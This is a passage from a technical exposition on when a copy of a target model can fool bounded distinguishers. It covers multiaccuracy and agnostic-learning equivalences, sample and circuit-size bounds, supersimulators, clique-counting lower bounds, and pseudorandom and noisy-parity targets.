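The copier needs only a *weak agnostic learner*, which Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) define in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* using two parameters, α and β. Whenever some function in the class has correlation at least α with the labels, the learner must return a function with correlation at least β. The returned function need not come from the class, and β may be much smaller than α. The copier can shift its copy along whatever function the learner returns. Each shift reduces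 the error by at least β², so there are at most 1/(4β²) shifts. When the learner no longer finds such a function, every distinguisher has an advantage below α. Casacuberta and colleagues also show that α is nearly the best limit possible, because in general no algorithm that relies on such a learner can bring the advantages below α/2.

For some classes, the copier doesn't need an explicit search. If the distinguishers correspond to a modest list of functions, the copier can fit a linear or logistic regression with those functions as inputs. At the best fit, the errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every input, which is what multiaccuracy requires. The regression therefore fools every distinguisher on the list and every weighted sum of them.

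For other classes, such as halfspaces, the search is believed to be infeasible. A *halfspace* is a function that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs only whether the sum exceeds a threshold. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), one can turn any auditor that finds calibration violations over halfspaces into a weak agnostic learner with the same running time and number of samples. Classic hardness results for agnostic learning of halfspaces therefore apply even to calibration auditing.

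That result shows that auditing is hard, but a copier might produce a good copy without auditing one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) ruled this out for multicalibration by showing that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning. The same question for multiaccuracy, and so for distinguishers that receive only a prompt and an answer, stayed open until November 2026.

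### From fooling distinguishers to agnostic learning

In the paper that contains the first-bit, last-bit example, Casacuberta and colleagues showed that multiaccuracy and agnostic learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. They assume an *oracle*, a black box that receives labelled data and returns a predictor that is multiaccurate for a class. They prove that O(1/ε⁵) calls to this oracle, with tolerance proportional to ε², are enough for agnostic learning to within ε. In the other direction, as the loop shows, O(1/ε²) calls to an agnostic learner are enough for multiaccuracy.

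A single call to the oracle isn't enough. The 2025 paper showed that a multiaccurate predictor can be independent of the labels even when some function in the class has correlation ½ with them, so no processing of its predictions can recover information about the labels. It also showed that a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated is enough, because answering yes where it predicts a probability above ½ and no elsewhere does at least as well as the best function in the class. The new proof therefore has to call the oracle many times to obtain calibration or something close to it.

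Averaging the predictors from repeated oracle calls reduces error in the first-bit, last-bit example, but it can still fall short of agnostic learning. In this example, the target's answer is the last bit, and the distinguishers see only the answer and the number of ones. Let the prompts have 101 bits, written as +1 and −1. The oracle may return the first bit as its predictor, then the second bit on the next call, then the third. Each of these is uncorrelated with the last bit and has a mean squared error of 2. Averaging t of them reduces the error to 1 + 1/t, because the noise in the guesses cancels, and makes the predictor much less overconfident. But the average is still uncorrelated with the last bit. The majority vote over all 101 bits depends only on the number of ones and has a correlation of about 0.08 with the last bit, so an agnostic learner with a small enough tolerance has to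 do nearly that well. Plain averaging can't do that unless the oracle at some point returns a predictor that uses the last bit.

Casacuberta and colleagues' algorithm forces the oracle to return useful predictors. In each round, the algorithm computes a running average of the oracle's past predictors, with more weight on recent ones. It converts this average into a guess at the label, which is −1 if the average is below −ε, +1 if it is above ε, and proportional to the average in between. It then groups the inputs by the value of this guess, rounded to multiples of ε, and requests a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each of these levels. After O(1/ε²) rounds, it outputs a weighted average of all the guesses. In the example, the oracle cannot keep returning useless bits. Once the running average covers the first 100 bits, its value and the total number of ones determine the last bit,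 so a predictor that ignores the last bit would not be multiaccurate within the levels.

The proof treats each input separately, as a game played over rounds. In each round, the algorithm guesses and the oracle then reveals its new prediction for that input. Basing each guess on the average of past predictions is called *follow the leader*, and a slightly smoothed version does almost as well as the best fixed guess chosen in hindsight. So when guesses are scored against labels simulated from the oracle's predictions, the algorithm does almost as well as guessing c(x) at each input x, for every function c in the class. Multiaccuracy lets one replace the simulated labels with real ones without changing the scores much. The score for c changes little because the oracle's predictors fool c, and the score for the algorithm's guesses changes little because the predictors have the right average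 at every level of the guess. The guesses are therefore about as good as c on real labels too.

The algorithm needs guarantees within a single level, but the oracle works only for a fixed distribution of inputs, so the algorithm can't just delete the inputs outside that level. It keeps the real labels inside the level and replaces those outside with random labels drawn from the oracle's previous predictor. The first call may produce large errors inside the level that offset errors outside it. But over T calls, the error terms from outside the level have the form "previous prediction minus current prediction", so all but the first and last predictions cancel in the sum. The average of the T predictors is therefore accurate inside the level up to the oracle's tolerance plus about 1/T.

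The total of 1/ε⁵ calls is the product of about 1/ε² rounds, about 1/ε levels per round, and about 1/ε² calls per level, since the accuracy within a level has to be about ε². Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the 1/ε² rounds are necessary for algorithms that combine the oracle's predictions input by input. They leave open whether fewer calls to the original oracle could suffice. They also report that the idea of conditioning on levels came from the language model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, as did an early version of the main loop, which needed exponentially many calls.

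A variant of the algorithm produces multicalibrated predictors in O(1/ε³) rounds. A copier that can always fool distinguishers without access to the predictions can therefore be converted, with polynomial overhead, into one that also fools distinguishers with sample access. This holds even though the second standard is stricter for any single copy.

### Lower bounds that carry over

The equivalence turns lower bounds for agnostic learning into lower bounds for copying. The most useful ones concern *statistical-query algorithms*, which see averages over the data instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the data to within a tolerance τ. Many standard methods work this way, including gradient descent, polynomial regression and methods based on moments.

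Suppose a statistical-query algorithm could produce multiaccurate predictors for every labelling. The reduction would run it on partly artificial labels, so one has to check that averages over those labels are available. If m(x) is 1 inside the current level and 0 outside, and p(x) is the previous predictor, the average artificial label at an input x with real label y is

$$m(x)\,y+(1-m(x))\,p(x).$$

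Labels take only two values, so the average of any function of input and artificial label equals the average of some other bounded function of input and real label. Since the algorithm has access to m and p, it can answer each query about the artificial data with one query about the real data, at the same tolerance τ. The reduction therefore stays within the statistical-query framework, so a lower bound for agnostic learning in that framework also rules out the copier.

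Earlier work found that, for uniformly random bit strings and a broad family of classes, the difficulty of agnostic learning by statistical queries depends on the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the functions in the class. Others extended this to Gaussian inputs. Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that the same degree also determines how hard it is to fool the class. If low-degree polynomials approximate the distinguishers well, fitting them gives an efficient copier. Otherwise, no efficient statistical-query copier can work for every target. These bounds don't cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways.

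### One target or every labelling

The reduction needs an oracle that works for every target because it gives the oracle labels that no real target produced, such as true answers on one level mixed with the oracle's own past predictions on the others. A copier built for a single target, or for a known family of targets, may fail on those labels, and then we can't conclude anything about it from the reduction. The input distribution can stay fixed, since the reduction changes only the labels.

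The hidden-halves world illustrates the difference. Suppose the distinguishers are all efficient procedures. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do agnostic learning for that class, so no efficient copier can fool it for every target. But someone who knows that the target comes from the hidden-halves world can fool the entire class by outputting ½ on every prompt, without seeing any answers. Showing that a particular target is hard to copy under the weaker standard therefore requires an argument about that target.

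Hu and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the inputs are split into two equal halves. The copier knows that the target always outputs no on the first half, but the target could do anything on the second. The copier needs no data to fool distinguishers that ignore the second half. If the distinguishers instead ignore the first half but can compute anything on the second, it must learn the target's probabilities there almost exactly. The two classes are the same except that the halves are swapped, so they are equally rich by any measure that depends only on the distinguishers. What the copier has to learn depends on how the possible targets and the distinguishers overlap.

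### How many outputs the copier needs

Searching may take exponential time, but the copier needs only a modest number of answers from the target. To estimate the advantages of N distinguishers to within about ε, with failure probability δ, it needs on the order of log(N/δ)/ε² examples. It can use the same examples for all the distinguishers, but it can't safely reuse them in the next round, because the updated copy depends on them and may have overfit to them. Dwork and colleagues take a fresh batch in each of the 1/ε² rounds, for a total of about log(N/(δε))/ε⁴ examples.

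A better method, used in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026), takes the examples one at a time. It predicts each answer from the earlier examples and then updates, so each example tests a predictor that hasn't yet seen it. For each new input, the final copy picks one of the stored predictors at random. After n examples, the largest advantage any of the N distinguishers has against this copy is on the order of √(log N / n). Keeping that advantage below ε takes only about log(N)/ε² examples, and a matching lower bound shows that the worst case requires that many. For the 100-gate circuits, the natural logarithm of N is about 1,300. With ε = 0.05, roughly half a million answers would be enough, up to a constant factor, though trying all 2¹⁹⁰⁰ circuits on them would still be impossible.

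If the distinguishers receive only answers, choosing a predictor at random makes no difference, because drawing an answer from it gives the same distribution as drawing one from the average of the predictors. Once the copy must also be calibrated, its stated probabilities matter, and Lu and colleagues show that a randomised copy then needs fewer examples than a fixed one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the rate for full multicalibration, about 1/ε³ when the number of groups grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. The original algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure. The table compares the rates for N tests. Its last column ignores constants and, except in the main terms, logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

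| Requirement | Examples needed | With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log N/ε² | 140,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, randomised copy | log N/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 | 240,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, fixed copy | log N/ε² + (log N)^(1/3)/ε^2.67 | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | log N/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1,140,000 |

Multicalibration no longer requires extra examples if the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks. With k groups, one can divide the inputs into at most 2ᵏ cells according to which groups they belong to, and predict the average answer in each cell. This takes on the order of 2ᵏ/ε² examples, which is practical for three groups but not for fifty.

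Counting distinguishers is too crude when the class is infinite. For example, take one distinguisher for each number k, which outputs 1 if the prompt is longer than k and the answer is yes. There are infinitely many, but they are so similar that the copier can estimate their acceptance rates together. Hu and colleagues replace the logarithm of the number of distinguishers with the *fat-shattering dimension*. A set of inputs is shattered with margin γ if each input can be given a reference value such that, for every way of marking the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ above the reference value on every input marked "above" and at least γ below it on every input marked "below". The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. For the length distinguishers it is 1, because none of them can output 1 on a short prompt and 0 on a longer one when both answers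 are yes.

Hu and colleagues show that, when nothing is known about the target or the distribution of prompts, the number of examples the copier needs to fool a class to within a tolerance ε is at least about one eighth of the class's dimension at margin 12ε. It is at most, up to logarithmic factors, the dimension at margin ε/25 divided by ε⁴. If the dimension is infinite at a small margin, then no fixed number of examples is enough to fool the class to a correspondingly small tolerance, even with unlimited computing time.

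The number of answers needed changes if the copier already knows the distribution of prompts and a family that contains the target. Hu and colleagues let M be the size of the largest set of targets in the family such that, for each pair, some distinguisher separates the two with an advantage above 2ε. No copy can be within ε of two of these targets, so the copier has to work out which one it faces. With the prompts fixed, n yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so they can lead to at most 2ⁿ different copies. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the copier therefore needs at least log₂((1 − δ)M) answers. If M is about a million and δ is small, that is at least 20 answers.

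Instead of using the loop, the matching algorithm by Hu and colleagues chooses a finite list of representative distinguishers, estimates how often each accepts the target's answers, and selects a member of the family that matches all the estimates. The number of examples it needs is again within a polynomial factor in 1/ε of the lower bound, though it may take exponential time. Hu and colleagues also prove that the more natural approach, choosing the best fit to the data from a finite list of representative targets, can require too many examples, because a few examples may misrepresent how often some of the distinguishers accept the target.

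Removing distinguishers never increases the amount of data the copier needs, and often reduces it, as long as the target belongs to the assumed family. But if the target may lie outside the family, and the copier only has to do nearly as well as the family's best member, removing distinguishers can increase the amount of data needed. Some member of the family may fool the remaining distinguishers almost perfectly, so the copier has to meet a much higher standard.

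## How large the copy must be

Every round of the correction loop adds to the copy, so a copy that distinguishers cannot tell from the target might still be too large to run. *Size* means the number of gates in the circuit that computes the copy's probability of yes for a given prompt. When distinguishers see only a prompt, an answer and perhaps the copy's probability for that prompt, a small copy always exists, however complex the target is. The known bounds on the copy's size become enormous once distinguishers can query the copy or read its code. When they can query it, there is strong evidence that the copy must sometimes require almost as much computation as the target.

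### Small copies of arbitrarily complex targets

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma* in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2008). For every target, size s and tolerance ε, there is a circuit of size O(s/ε²) that no distinguisher with at most s gates can tell from the target with advantage greater than ε. Complexity theorists call such a circuit a *simulator*.

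One of the two proofs is essentially the correction loop. Each shift adds a distinguisher of s gates to the circuit twice, once for each possible answer, along with a few gates for arithmetic. If the arithmetic takes at most s gates, each shift adds at most 3s, and the 100 shifts allowed for ε = 0.05 give a finished copy of about 300s gates. A copy of about 300,000 gates is therefore enough to fool every distinguisher with 1,000 gates, even if the target is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated answers.

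Most such tables have no statistically close copy of practical size, because there are far more tables than small circuits. For most tables of answers to 100-bit prompts, no circuit with fewer than 10²⁷ gates comes within total variation distance 0.1. If the table is completely random, a copy that always gives probability ½ is enough to fool bounded distinguishers, as in the world of hidden halves. The lemma is more useful for targets that mix simple rules with apparent noise, because the copy must then reproduce any rules the distinguishers can detect.

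The other proof treats copying as a game in which one player picks a small copy and the other picks a distinguisher. By the minimax theorem, either some random mixture of small copies fools every distinguisher, or some mixture of distinguishers has a noticeable advantage against every small copy. The second case is impossible because a few distinguishers drawn from the mixture behave on average almost like the whole mixture. A small copy can compute their average response to each prompt and give the target's average answer over all prompts with the same average response, which leaves the mixture with almost no advantage. This proof gives a somewhat larger copy, with roughly 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

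The lemma takes its name from graph theory. For example, the target could be a social network, where a prompt is a pair of people and the answer is yes if they are friends. Each distinguisher corresponds to two groups of people and outputs 1 if the pair links the two groups and the answer is yes. The lemma gives a simplified network with nearly the right number of friendships between any two groups. The complexity of this simplified network depends on ε but not on the number of people.

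A copy that passes can be far from the target only if every small circuit is also far from the target. Suppose some small circuit f agrees with the target on 99% of prompts. A distinguisher can compute f and output 1 when the answer it receives matches. It outputs 1 on 99% of the target's answers, so if ε = 0.01, it must output 1 on at least 98% of the copy's. The copy therefore differs from f on at most 2% of prompts. Since f differs from the target on 1%, the copy differs from the target on at most 3%, which is twice f's error plus ε. Trevisan and colleagues conclude that the copy is essentially the best efficient approximation to the target, up to this factor of two in the error.

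The lemma also covers targets without prompts, such as a source of n-bit strings. Here the crude copier that repeats stored outputs fools distinguishers of size s if its list has length s times a polynomial in 1/ε. If the target gives no string a probability above 2ᵏ/2ⁿ, Trevisan and colleagues construct a copy that also respects this limit, with size s times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2ᵏ. A short list cannot respect the limit. The new copy picks a string x at random, computes a number h(x) between 0 and 1, outputs x with that probability, and otherwise tries again.

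### Why the copy is larger than its distinguishers

Trevisan and colleagues showed that, in general, no single small copy can fool every distinguisher of polynomial size. For copies with at most S gates, they pick a target at random from a family of hash functions, which are polynomials with t coefficients over a field of 2ⁿ elements. The target's answer to a prompt is one bit of the polynomial's value at that prompt, and its answers to any t prompts are independent coin tosses.

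When t is a large enough multiple of S log S, any particular circuit with S gates is extremely unlikely to agree with the target on more than 55% of prompts. There are about 2^(S log S) circuits of that size, and the probabilities for all of them add up to less than 1. The family therefore contains a polynomial that no circuit with S gates matches on more than 55% of prompts.

But anyone who has the polynomial's coefficients can evaluate it with about nS gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. A distinguisher of that size can compute the target's answer and output 1 if it matches the answer it received. It always outputs 1 on the target's answers and at most 55% of the time on the copy's, so its advantage is at least 0.45. So no copy with S gates can fool distinguishers about n times larger on this target.

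The second counterexample has no prompts. It uses an *extractor*, a function that produces a nearly unbiased bit from any sufficiently random source that a circuit of limited size can generate. The target picks uniformly among the strings on which the extractor outputs 1, so the extractor always outputs 1 on the target's strings. On strings from a small copy whose outputs are varied enough, it outputs 1 only about half the time. The extractor is only polynomially larger than the copies it distinguishes from the target.

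A third barrier concerns the factor 1/ε². Chen, Chung and Liao proved in 2018 that a copy which uses the distinguishers only as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times (recounted in Dwork and Tankala, 2026, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*). The correction loop builds copies of this kind.

### When distinguishers can query the copy or read its code

Letting distinguishers see the copy's probability for the prompt does not change the bound. The circuit has already computed its current probability by the time it evaluates the next distinguisher, so it can pass the number on through a wire. Queries cost more because they may concern other prompts. To evaluate a distinguisher that makes q queries, the new circuit needs q complete copies of the old one, and each shift evaluates the distinguisher twice. If sₜ is the size after t shifts, Dwork and colleagues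 obtain

$$s_{t+1}\le 3s+(2q+1)\,s_t.$$

Each shift adds a fixed number of gates when there are no queries, but with q queries it multiplies the size by at least 2q + 1 in this bound. For ten queries and ε = 0.25, the loop makes at most four shifts and the copy has at most about 220,000s gates. With ε = 0.05, the loop may make a hundred, and the bound rises to about 10¹³² times s.

Distinguishers that read the copy's code must grow with it. If their size can be a fixed power of the code's length, each shift can raise the copy's size to a fixed power instead of multiplying it by a fixed number. For distinguishers of quadratic size, each shift multiplies the bound's exponent by four, so the exponent is 256 after four shifts. The growth is much slower if the distinguishers can use only a little of the code. In the table, d is the number of bits in a prompt.

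| What the distinguishers can use | Size of copy that is enough |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, with or without the copy's probability | O(s/ε²) |
| The code, but with only about the square root of its length in extra gates | O(s/ε⁴) |
| Up to q queries to the copy | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| The code, with polynomially many gates | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

None of these bounds depends on the target's complexity. But an exact copy passes every test, so the copy never has to be larger than the target. For a model that somebody already runs, this gives a far better bound than the last two rows do. The open question is whether the copy can be much smaller than the target when distinguishers can query it.

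### Checking hard answers with easier ones

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that sometimes it cannot. Their target counts *cliques*, sets of vertices in a graph where every two are neighbours. Trying every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about nᵏ steps. Faster methods exist, but their exponents also grow in proportion to k. A method that avoided this growth would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard it is to solve logical formulas.

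Each prompt consists of a level j between 1 and m, a graph and some random bits. The target counts the cliques of size j in the graph and writes the count in binary. The random bits select some of the binary digits, and the target answers yes if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. One answer reveals little about the count, but someone with reliable answers for many selections can reconstruct it.

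There is one distinguisher for each level, and it outputs 0 on prompts from all other levels. On its own level, it works out the correct answer and outputs 1 if the answer it received is the same. Counting large cliques directly would take too long, so it uses an identity. Let Cⱼ(G) be the number of cliques of size j in a graph G, and let Gᵥ be the graph formed by the neighbours of a vertex v. Then

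$$j\cdot C_j(G)=\sum_v C_{j-1}(G_v).$$

A clique of size j that contains v consists of v and a clique of size j − 1 among v's neighbours. The sum therefore counts each clique of size j once for each of its j members. In a group of four people who all know each other, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs who know each other, so the sum is 12. Dividing by j = 3 gives 4 triangles.

The distinguisher for level j can therefore query the copy for the number of cliques of size j − 1 in each of n smaller graphs, add up the counts and divide by j. This takes about n³ steps at every level, because the copy supplies the counts for the smaller cliques. The distinguisher for level 1 needs no queries, since it only counts vertices.

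This method needs correct answers from the level below, but a copy that passes the distinguishers' tests may still be wrong on some graphs, including those the distinguisher queries. Goldreich and Rothblum showed in 2018 how to get around this problem by computing any graph's clique count from the clique counts of a few random-looking graphs. Their method works with probability at least 2/3 as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers on such graphs are wrong. The distinguisher repeats it several times and takes the majority result.

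The proof then goes up level by level. Each level accounts for a fraction 1/m of the prompts, and the tolerance is ε = 1/(100m).

- At level 1, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 1/m on the target's answers, so it must do so with probability at least 0.99/m on the copy's. At most 1% of the copy's answers at this level are therefore wrong. If the copy's probability rounds to the wrong answer on some prompt, the copy gives the wrong answer there at least half the time. Its rounded answers are therefore right on at least 98% of prompts.
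- At a higher level j, suppose the copy's rounded answers are right on at least 94% of prompts at level j − 1. The distinguisher for level j can then recognise right and wrong answers at least 99% of the time. To fool it, the copy must be wrong less than 3% of the time, so its rounded answers at level j are again right on at least 94% of prompts.

Since the 94% does not shrink from one level to the next, the argument can be repeated up to level m. Combining the copy with Goldreich and Rothblum's method then gives an algorithm that counts cliques of size m in any graph and calls the copy only a modest number of times. The copy therefore cannot run much faster than the best counting algorithm. If clique counting needs large circuits, the copy must also be large.

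Suppose the fastest known counting algorithms are essentially optimal. With m = 30 and ε = 1/3,000, each distinguisher then takes about n³ steps, but a copy that fools all 30 takes at least about n²⁰. If the distinguishers could not query the copy, the regularity lemma would give a copy of size roughly n³/ε² that fools distinguishers with the same running time. Once they can query it, the weaker standard barely reduces how large a copy of this target must be. As ε shrinks, the lower bound's exponent grows like 1/ε and the upper bound's like 1/ε², so the exact size required is not known.

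Dwork and colleagues prove another version on the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no polynomial-time randomised algorithm. In this version, no polynomial-time copy can fool a certain collection of polynomial-time distinguishers. The proof replaces clique counting with a problem from Trevisan and Vadhan that has the same kind of levels. But the target may take exponential time to run, and the tolerance must shrink as prompts get longer. The clique version is closer to a realistic copying problem because, for any fixed m, its target runs in polynomial time and its tolerance is constant.

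### Fixing the target before the size

The hash-function counterexample depends on fixing the copy's size first and then choosing as the target a polynomial too complex for copies of that size. Dwork and Tankala (2025) showed in *Supersimulators* that this barrier disappears if the target is chosen first. A copy with about nS gates can then compute the polynomial exactly, so no distinguisher of any size has an advantage.

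Something similar is possible for every target. Given a deterministic target, a power k and a tolerance ε, there is a size s for which some copy with at most s gates fools all distinguishers with up to sᵏ gates. Dwork and Tankala call such a copy a *supersimulator*. The right size depends on the target, but it always lies between n and

$$n^{k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}},$$

and this range is the same for all targets.

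One can prove this by running the correction loop with distinguishers that grow with the copy. The loop starts with a copy of size n and checks whether it fools all distinguishers of size nᵏ. If it does, the copy is a supersimulator. If not, the loop shifts the copy along a distinguisher that detects it. The new copy has somewhat more than nᵏ gates, and the next check uses distinguishers whose size is the k-th power of the new copy's size. The usual bound on the number of shifts still holds, so some copy passes after at most 1/(4ε²) failures. The code-access construction of Dwork and colleagues already contained this argument, since distinguishers that read a copy's code are larger than the copy. Dwork and Tankala were the first to explore what it implies for complexity theory.

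For many parameters, the upper limit on the copy's size is too high to be useful. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give it as n to the power 10³⁰⁰. Counting at most 25 failures lowers the exponent to about 100²⁵, or 10⁵⁰. But a lookup table with about 2ⁿ gates can copy any target exactly, and it is smaller than even this reduced limit for prompts shorter than about 10⁵² bits. Weaker requirements give more useful limits. With k = 2 and ε = 0.25, the limit is roughly n¹⁶, which is smaller than a lookup table for prompts longer than about 150 bits. If the distinguishers only have to be twice as large as the copy, each shift multiplies the size by about five, so four shifts multiply it by 625.

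A supersimulator does not help a copier who has to fool a judge of a known size, because the size s that works for the target may be larger than the judge, and in the hash-function example it has to be. Supersimulators are useful in proofs where the distinguishers' size can vary with the target.

A distinguisher larger than the copy can contain the copy's circuit, so it needs no special access. Access gives smaller distinguishers the same ability to evaluate the copy, which is why it makes such a difference. A distinguisher without access can reproduce q queries using about q times as many gates as the copy has. A supersimulator with a large enough k therefore fools distinguishers that query it, and after its probabilities are rounded it is also multicalibrated. This means the clique argument applies to supersimulators too. If clique counting needs large circuits, any limit on supersimulator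 size that holds for all targets must have an exponent that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

Dwork and Tankala point out a parallel with an earlier theorem about neural networks. The network with the smallest squared error for its size automatically gives multicalibrated predictions, except at a limited number of sizes. The intuition is similar to theirs. A distinguisher with a noticeable advantage could be used to build a slightly larger network with lower error, and the error can fall substantially only a limited number of times as the size grows.

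## Pseudorandom targets and who holds the secret

A copy of the clique target must be large even if it only has to fool efficient distinguishers that can query it. For pseudorandom targets, how much this weaker standard helps depends on who holds the target's secret.

### Random bits as a copy

A target can produce each output by using a pseudorandom generator to stretch a fresh 128-bit seed to 256 bits. As with the 100-bit seed earlier, the total variation distance between its outputs and uniform bits is almost 1, here at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. Trying every seed would reveal the difference, but would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second, so uniform bits pass as a copy of the target if the generator is sound. They pass even if the distinguisher has the generator's full code, because it still lacks the seed used for the output it is judging.

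A copier that has the code can copy the target exactly by running the generator on its own seeds. This target therefore shows how far apart the two standards are, but it isn't hard to copy. A hard target needs a secret that stays the same from one output to the next. In the targets of Kearns and colleagues, the secret is the fixed key of a pseudorandom function F, and each output is a random n-bit string x followed by F(x).

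To prove that nobody can copy these targets efficiently, Sweke and colleagues use the exam for pseudorandom functions, in which a tester queries F, names a fresh input and has to tell the true value from a random string. The tester queries F on random inputs, gives the resulting pairs to the copier, and draws one output (x, y) from the finished copy. If x is new, the tester names x in the exam and picks y if it is one of the two strings offered. Otherwise the tester guesses. Every output of the target is a correct pair, so a copy within distance ε of it outputs a correct pair with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and a copier that succeeds half the time, the tester passes about 72% of exams, which is impossible if F is pseudorandom. Sweke and colleagues use a looser bound and get an advantage over guessing of only 1/(7n), which is enough for the proof. The tester does better than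 guessing for any fixed ε below 1, so no efficient copier can get even within distance 0.9 of these targets.

Under the weaker standard, a copy that outputs a random x followed by a random y can fool anyone without the key. Someone with the key can compute F(x) and compare it with y. The two always match for the target, but match with probability only 2⁻ⁿ for the copy.

### Noisy parity

A target with yes-or-no answers shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Its secret is a string of n bits, and each prompt is a random string of the same length. The *parity* of a prompt is 0 if the prompt and the secret share ones in an even number of positions, and 1 otherwise. For example, the secret 1011 and the prompt 1110 share ones in the first and third positions, so the parity is 0. The target answers with the parity 90% of the time and the opposite bit 10% of the time, while the copy answers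 by coin flip.

On every prompt, the copy's probability for each answer is off by 0.4, so the total variation distance is 0.4. A distinguisher that has the secret achieves the full 0.4 advantage by outputting 1 when the answer equals the parity, which happens 90% of the time for the target and 50% for the copy. In the correction loop, one shift along this distinguisher would move the copy's probabilities from ½ to 0.9 and 0.1, making the copy exact. The only difficulty is finding the right parity among 2ⁿ candidates.

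Without noise, the secret would be easy to find, because each example is a linear equation in the secret's bits, and slightly more than n examples usually determine it. Noise prevents this only if the secret is long. With 100 bits, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A copier can solve that many batches of equations and check each solution on further examples. With 1,000 bits, the chance falls to about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) states the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can use the examples to find even a string that matches more than three quarters of the secret's bits.

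A distinguisher that receives only one prompt and answer and doesn't have the secret fails even without this assumption. Its advantage is 0.4 times the correlation between the secret parity and the function A(z,1) − A(z,0), which measures how its output on prompt z depends on the answer. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. For a random 1,000-bit secret, the typical advantage is therefore below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, however much computing power the distinguisher has.

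The assumption matters once the distinguisher has also collected other outputs of the target, since about 1,900 examples contain enough information to determine a 1,000-bit secret. Suppose an efficient distinguisher could use such examples to tell noisy parities from coin flips. To find the first bit of the secret, one could replace the first bit of every prompt with a new random bit and leave the answers unchanged. The examples are still noisy parities if the secret's first bit is 0, but the answers are independent of the prompts if it is 1. Running the distinguisher would show which case holds, and repeating this for each position would recover the whole secret.

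### Generators and evaluators again

Golowich and colleagues show that noisy parity is also a very small language model. The model generates the prompt one bit at a time and then the answer, and it only has to store the parity so far, so a two-dimensional hidden state is enough. It belongs to a family of models that update their hidden state with a linear map determined by the latest token. Golowich and colleagues propose this family as a simplified theory of real language models because they found that the predictions of models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma approximately have the low-rank structure that characterises it. They conclude that, under the noisy-parity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every model in the family from samples to within a small total variation distance.

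It isn't specified whether the copy is a generator or an evaluator, but the argument works much better for evaluators. An evaluator shows which answer is more likely for any prompt, and for most prompts that answer is the parity. Flipping the i-th bit of a prompt changes the parity exactly when the i-th bit of the secret is 1. One can therefore recover each bit of the secret by comparing the likelier answers for many pairs of prompts that differ only in that position and taking a majority vote.

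A generator picks its own prompts, so nobody can make it answer two neighbouring ones. It can also produce new examples without the secret. To do this, it can store some of the target's outputs and add two of them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. This gives a new prompt and answer. The answer is correct if both original answers were correct or both were wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A distinguisher that has the secret but not the stored list has an advantage of only 0.08. Statistically, the copy is still far from the target, because it can produce only as many outputs as there are pairs on the list.

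Sweke and colleagues met the same obstacle with *weak* pseudorandom functions, which look random on random examples but perhaps not under queries. Noisy parity is a candidate if the function may be randomised. They conjecture that weak pseudorandom functions also yield targets that no efficient algorithm can learn to generate. Their proof for ordinary pseudorandom functions doesn't carry over, because the exam requires the true value at an input that the copy picked, and nobody can look that up with only random examples.

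The published results therefore differ in what they rule out. For pseudorandom functions, an efficient copier cannot produce a statistically close generator. It cannot produce an evaluator either, because it could then pass the exam by comparing the probabilities the evaluator gives the two strings. For noisy parity, the proof covers only evaluators, and the claim about generators is still a conjecture.

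Both kinds of hardness for noisy parity disappear if the copier can choose prompts and see the target's probabilities. A prompt with a single 1 in position i reveals the i-th bit of the secret, so n queries are enough to recover it. Golowich and colleagues prove that, with such queries, a copier can efficiently learn any model in their family to within any chosen total variation distance.

### Choosing the distinguisher before or after the secret

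Whether a coin-flip copy passes depends on the order in which one chooses the distinguisher and the secret. Let P_k be the target with secret k, and Q_k the copy that the copier makes from its outputs. Cryptographers usually fix the distinguisher and then draw the secret at random. The copy passes if, for every A in the class,

$$\left|\Pr_{k,\;y\sim P_k}[A(y)=1]-\Pr_{k,\;y\sim Q_k}[A(y)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

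The alternative is to fix the secret and then consider every distinguisher. The copy passes if, for nearly every k and for every A in the class,

$$\left|\Pr_{y\sim P_k}[A(y)=1]-\Pr_{y\sim Q_k}[A(y)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

In the second formula, A may depend on k, so a class of large enough circuits includes one with k built in. The class can be the same in both formulas, for example all circuits of polynomial size. The table gives the largest advantage such circuits have against a copy made of random bits, assuming the cryptography is sound.

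| Target | Distance from the copy | Distinguisher chosen first | Secret chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with a fresh 128-bit seed for each 256-bit output | at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ | negligible | negligible |
| Random x with F(x), fixed key | 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | negligible | 1 − 2⁻ⁿ |
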